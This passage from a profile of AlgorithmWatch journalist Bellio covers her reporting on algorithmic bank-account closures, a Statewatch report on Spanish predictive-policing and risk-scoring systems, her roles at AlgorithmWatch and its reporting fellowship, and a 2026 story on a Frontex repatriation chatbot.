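She didn't establish whether the software had failed or the university had begun to apply a different rule, and she acknowledged this in her headline. Most of the students she spoke to got a review, but some still had zeros when she published. The university had already stopped using face recognition after complaints to the AEPD. In the agency's view, the supervision no longer broke privacy rules after that change, but the change didn't help students with unexplained zeros.

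### "False Positives" and closed bank accounts

De-banking is when a bank blocks or closes a customer's account. AlgorithmWatch and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) spent six months investigating it for a three-episode podcast, released on January 1, 2 and 3, 2025. The project grew out of AlgorithmWatch's reporting fellowship. The credits in AlgorithmWatch's *False Positives* (2025) list Bellio as AlgorithmWatch's editor-in-chief for the series and as one of six people who reported and researched for the organization. Michaëla Cancela-Kieffer was editor-in-chief for AFP, which produced the podcast and helped with research and fact-checking in France, Britain and Turkey. The credits don't show who reported which case, but Bellio wrote the accompanying article, AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*.

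#### From an alert to a closed account

The law requires banks to look for money laundering and terrorist financing, and banks that fail to do so can be fined billions. Software checks customers' profiles and transactions against data from many other sources and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. A specialist is then supposed to review the alert before the bank decides what to do with the account.

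The banks' main defence is this human review. Jacques Sudre, chief compliance officer at the French bank La Banque Postale, said that 17,000 to 20,000 people in Paris alone assess such alerts across all the banks. He argued that these reviewers protect customers and keep errors to a minimum.

Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, explained that reviewers may close accounts they don't think are criminal because they don't want to be responsible if money laundering comes to light later. In an invented example, a bank earns €200 a year from a small business and would lose €1 million if the business turned out to be laundering money. Counting only one year's income, the bank does better to close the account if the chance of laundering is above 1 in 5,000. A reviewer could therefore be almost certain that the customer was honest and still recommend closing the account. More reviewers would not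 solve this problem, because missing a launderer would still cost the bank far more than losing an honest customer.

#### Atilio Andrade and Koffi Agodjro

Atilio Andrade, an Ecuadorian, runs a small business in Valencia that sends customers' money abroad. His bank blocked the accounts he used for it and never told him why. He moved to another bank, which froze his accounts almost immediately. After months of asking, he learned that the new bank had recorded his money transfers as currency exchange. An expert told the reporters that banks treat currency exchange as high-risk, so the mistake might have triggered the automated screening repeatedly. If so, the software may have worked as intended, but on mislabeled transfers. Andrade spent two years fighting the decisions.

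His first bank denied using artificial intelligence to close accounts. The reporters then obtained compliance documents showing that it used automated systems to detect "unusual and potentially suspected operations". When they confronted the bank, it conceded that algorithms played a part in its decisions but said that a person always made the final one. The documents are the strongest evidence in the investigation, but they don't show that the software flagged Andrade.

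Koffi Agodjro, an imam in France, was a chaplain for athletes at the 2024 Paris Olympics. He was at the Olympic Village when he discovered that the bank had closed his mosque's account. It gave no reason. The French Interior Ministry told him his case was not isolated, and other Muslim groups have had to keep opening accounts at new banks in case one freezes their money.

As Bellio says in her article, the investigation could not confirm that an algorithm caused either man's account to close. The podcast's title is therefore stronger than its evidence in these two cases, since nobody outside the banks knows whether a system flagged Andrade or Agodjro. Banks can also lawfully close accounts for other reasons, such as inactivity or too many bounced cheques.

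Bellio also wrote that errors like these are "very common". Based on data from some countries, the podcast's makers say there could be thousands of victims. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many accounts the banks flagged and how many of those customers had done nothing wrong. The secrecy that keeps customers from learning why they lost an account also makes these figures very difficult for journalists to find.

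Customers without an account can ask the central bank to choose a bank that must accept them, but the new account offers only restricted services. It is poorly suited to someone like Andrade, whose business is moving money.

The third episode covers a type of error that better software might not fix. Data brokers collect online accusations against refugees and dissidents, and banks use these accusations to judge how risky a customer is. Some of them come from the authoritarian governments those people fled. Even when the software matches a customer to the right record, the bank may turn away someone whose only offence was political opposition.

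## Research for rights groups and the journalism team at AlgorithmWatch, 2024 to 2026

Alongside her journalism, Bellio has researched public-sector algorithms for human rights organisations. Her 2024 Dataharvest biography lists Fair Trials, which works on criminal justice; EuroMed Rights, a network of groups from around the Mediterranean; and AlgoRace, a Spanish collective that studies racism in AI. It says she researched public administrations' use of algorithms and "tech at borders". Her AlgorithmWatch staff page mentions neither EuroMed Rights nor borders, so she probably did the border research for EuroMed Rights. Neither biography names a publication, and it is unclear what she did for Fair Trials. Her work with AlgoRace went into a report on police technology.

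### The Statewatch report on predictive policing

In June 2025, Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation in London, published *Nuevas tecnologías, viejas injusticias* (Ferris and Lyall, 2025). The report combined research that national teams carried out in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain in 2023 and 2024. Ferris and Lyall credit the Spanish research to Bellio, with Ana Valdivia and Javier Sánchez Monedero of AlgoRace as collaborators. Valdivia is the computer scientist whose study of the Basque police questionnaire Bellio had used in her April 2023 story.

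The teams interviewed academics, developers, police officers and people affected by the systems. They also read contracts, company brochures, internal evaluations and technical studies, and filed freedom of information requests. Authorities in all four countries refused or ignored such requests, often citing trade secrets or national security. In Spain, government departments refused several interview requests from AlgoRace, although officials were apparently willing to talk individually. Ferris and Lyall describe the methods of all four teams together, so it is unclear which parts of the Spanish work Bellio did.

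#### Predicting where crime will happen

Police in seven Spanish regions, including almost all the forces in Madrid, use a program from the Spanish company EuroCop to try to predict theft and other crimes. It can combine past crime records with socioeconomic data and video surveillance, and it produces heat maps and patrol routes.

Ferris and Lyall object that police records partly show where officers have looked for crime. Imagine two neighbourhoods with 100 offences each a month. Police patrol the first heavily and record 40 of its offences, but they record only 20 in the second. A program that learns from these records will rate the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous and send more patrols there, which will record still more offences. This effect should be strongest for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession, and weaker for burglary and car theft, which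 victims usually report. It may therefore matter less for EuroCop's program than Ferris and Lyall suggest.

The report's best evidence that such programs send police to poor and ethnic minority districts comes from Berlin and London. For Spain, Ferris and Lyall cite studies showing that police disproportionately stop people because of their racial, ethnic or religious appearance. These studies make a similar bias in the Spanish predictions likely but don't measure it.

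Spain's National Police also has a system called P3-DSS, which assigns patrol areas. It grouped Madrid's residents by continent and as Spaniards, other EU citizens or people from outside the EU. It then calculated a "police contact target" for each group, which is how much patrol time to assign to the group given its share of the area's population. Ferris and Lyall regard these groups as substitutes for race. The target's effect depends largely on how the police use it. If a group makes up 10% of a district and its target is 10% of patrol time, the target could stop officers from spending half their time on that group, or it could become a quota that sends officers looking for foreigners.

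#### Scoring people

The best-known Spanish system in the report is VioGén, which scores the danger to women who report a violent partner. It had assessed about 770,000 cases by September 2023. Police phone women with low scores to check on them, and may watch the home of a woman with an extreme score or assign her a patrol. Police follow the score in 95% of cases.

Ferris and Lyall criticise VioGén for relying on the officer's version of a complaint instead of the woman's testimony, much as Veripol did with robbery reports. They add that VioGén can only process violence that women report, and that migrant women, poor women and women with children face the greatest obstacles to reporting. Police would still miss unreported violence if they made every assessment without software.

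DRAVY is a less familiar tool that Spanish prisons use to look for signs of jihadist radicalisation. According to the report, it wrongly predicts a high risk for almost half of the people it assesses, and these inmates face stricter treatment. Taken literally, this means nearly 500 false alarms for every 1,000 inmates. But error rates are easy to misstate, as Bellio's own RisCanvi article shows. If the figure means that half of the tool's alarms are wrong, and it raises, say, 100 alarms per 1,000 inmates, only 50 would be false. Calculating either figure also requires knowing which inmates really were radicalised.

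The report also covers AI cameras, including a Bosch system that several towns in the Madrid region use to read number plates and help identify suspects. Police can search footage by hair colour, clothing, facial features or age. Unlike the face recognition at Madrid's bus station, a search by clothing doesn't need a database of suspects, so it can bring up anyone in a similar jacket. Madrid's municipal police had at least 83 AI cameras in January 2025 and planned to install 38 more. Ferris and Lyall found no concrete evidence that the Bosch system reduces crime.

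#### The call for a ban

Ferris and Lyall want governments to ban these systems and write that all the national teams reached the same conclusion. If a government doesn't ban a system, they ask for rigorous testing before use, public transparency and a meaningful way for people to seek redress.

They argue that the AI Act falls well short of this. The law bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. They say the exemption makes the ban useless, because police can always claim that the software only assists them. That is probably too strong, since the exemption also requires facts about a crime, and police may have none about a person flagged only by a profile. The word "solely" may leave a bigger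 gap, because adding one other kind of information could take a system outside the ban.

Their other criticisms are more convincing:

- The European Commission's guidelines leave predictions about places outside the ban. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have the final word.
- The law's transparency rules contain a major exemption for systems that police use to prevent, detect or investigate crime.
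- People can complain to a national authority, but the law doesn't oblige that authority to offer compensation.

Ferris and Lyall also note that most automated systems in European policing don't use AI. Some of them may therefore not be covered by the law at all.

A ban is easier to defend for DRAVY than for VioGén, because without VioGén police would still have to decide which women to protect first. Defenders of the Basque questionnaire also cite research in which such tools were generally more accurate than personal judgement. For VioGén, testing and transparency seem more useful than a ban.

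### Research and reporting

The Statewatch project had a different purpose from Bellio's journalism. Ferris and Lyall say they want to support campaigns for a ban. They also wrote the final text, so its wording and emphasis are theirs. While Bellio's article on RisCanvi gave space to the tool's creator and to a computer scientist who had not found it biased, Ferris and Lyall include no defence of it. They write that it is known to discriminate by socioeconomic status, because unstable work or relatives with criminal records raise an inmate's score.

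AlgorithmWatch took part in the same project through Sonja Peteranderl, who carried out its German research. She and Bellio had been in the first group of AlgorithmWatch fellows. Bellio's biographies mention her research for rights groups but don't discuss how it relates to her reporting.

AlgorithmWatch comes closest to addressing the overlap in its 2025 call for fellows. To the question of whether fellows must do advocacy, it answered, "No. Reporting and advocacy are separated activities." That answer covers fellows' duties but not how the organization separates the two for staff.

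The call's topics overlap with AlgorithmWatch's policy positions. The call invited proposals on the weakening of the AI Act and on lobbyists who promote longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Two weeks after the application deadline, AlgorithmWatch argued in a position paper that attention should go to accountability for AI instead of "AGI and Longtermist Abstractions". In June 2026 it called the new amendments to the AI Act a "rollback of AI safeguards". These are the organization's positions, so they aren't good evidence of Bellio's own views on regulation.

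### Her post at AlgorithmWatch

In late 2025, Bellio's social media profile called her interim head of journalism, and in March 2026 AlgorithmWatch's *Media resources* listed her as Head of Journalism. The same list gave that title to Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a French-German data journalist, with a note that he was on parental leave. By May 2026, AlgorithmWatch's page *Dr. Nicolas Kayser-Bril* listed him as Head of Journalism without the note, and Bellio's page listed her as a reporter, her latest known title.

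Bellio seems to have filled in for Kayser-Bril. The dates and how much of his job she took over are unclear, because AlgorithmWatch published articles by him every month from September 2025 to March 2026. He may have been on part-time leave or written some of them in advance.

### The reporting fellowship

Bellio was also involved in the fellowship that had first brought her to AlgorithmWatch. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Fellowship*, the programme has supported 34 journalists and researchers since 2023. AlgorithmWatch planned to run the fifth round from November 10, 2025 to May 10, 2026, but officially launched it in December 2025, when the fellows had six months of work ahead.

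Applicants had to live in Europe, in a country that was in the EU or the European Free Trade Association, had left the EU, or was a candidate to join it. They needed good English but no background in computer science. AlgorithmWatch wanted stories about real cases in Europe that would reveal new information or include people usually left out of debates on AI. It ruled out product news and academic theory.

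Each successful proposal received €7,400 before tax, which partners on a joint project had to share. That is about €1,230 a month, so most fellows would have needed other income. They also got mentoring, help with publication and a meeting in Berlin. They could sell their stories to any outlet but had to publish them under a licence that lets others reuse them with credit.

AlgorithmWatch (2025) announced eight fellows from around 150 submissions. It had planned to choose at most six applicants, and joint projects may explain the difference. The round focused on digital surveillance and on the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent.

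The call gave Bellio's email address for applicants unsure whether their idea was suitable. She probably helped run the round, but her listing as a contact doesn't show whether she chose the fellows or edited their work.

Six stories in AlgorithmWatch's fellowship collection probably come from this round. They fit its themes, and none appears in AlgorithmWatch's *Stories* up to March 6, 2026, so they seem to have come out later. Three deal with sexual images. One covers sex workers and deepfakes, another covers victims of AI-generated child abuse material in small French towns, and the third covers the slow regulation of such material. A fourth story is about chatbots that recommend anti-abortion websites to pregnant people.

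The remaining two are closest to Bellio's own subjects. One examines how Dutch police kept using predictive policing for a decade without evidence that it worked. The other reports that Georgia's government spent two years building a face recognition system with technology from a Moscow company linked to Russia's security service, and that the system has severely affected demonstrators.

The fellowship accepts people who work in advocacy. Ana Ornelas, one of its eight fellows, is a policy officer for the European Sex Workers Alliance and probably wrote the story on sex workers and deepfakes. Her job gives her access to people who might not talk to an outsider, but she also has a stake in the subject.

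### The 2026 stories

It is harder to tell which of AlgorithmWatch's own 2026 stories Bellio wrote. The organization published six between January and early March, and Kayser-Bril's page lists five of them as his work. The sixth, *Frontex is building an ‘AI chatbot app’ to encourage repatriations* (2026), is about border technology, but its author is unclear.

Frontex, the EU's border agency, is developing an app for people who leave Europe voluntarily or are deported. The app's chatbot is supposed to answer questions about financial help and legal procedures in languages such as Arabic, Urdu and Pashto, although its source material is only in English. A Polish company is building the app for €500,000, including maintenance, and connecting an existing language model to Frontex's information.

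AlgorithmWatch obtained the internal documents through freedom of information requests. They show that Frontex's fundamental rights office found no "high-risk use of AI", so the agency didn't have to assess the app's effect on fundamental rights. The office still made 28 recommendations in July 2025. The first was to find firmer support for the app's main justification, that access to information increases voluntary returns. The documents don't establish how accurate the chatbot's answers are, and someone who gets wrong legal advice may agree to leave before discovering the mistake.
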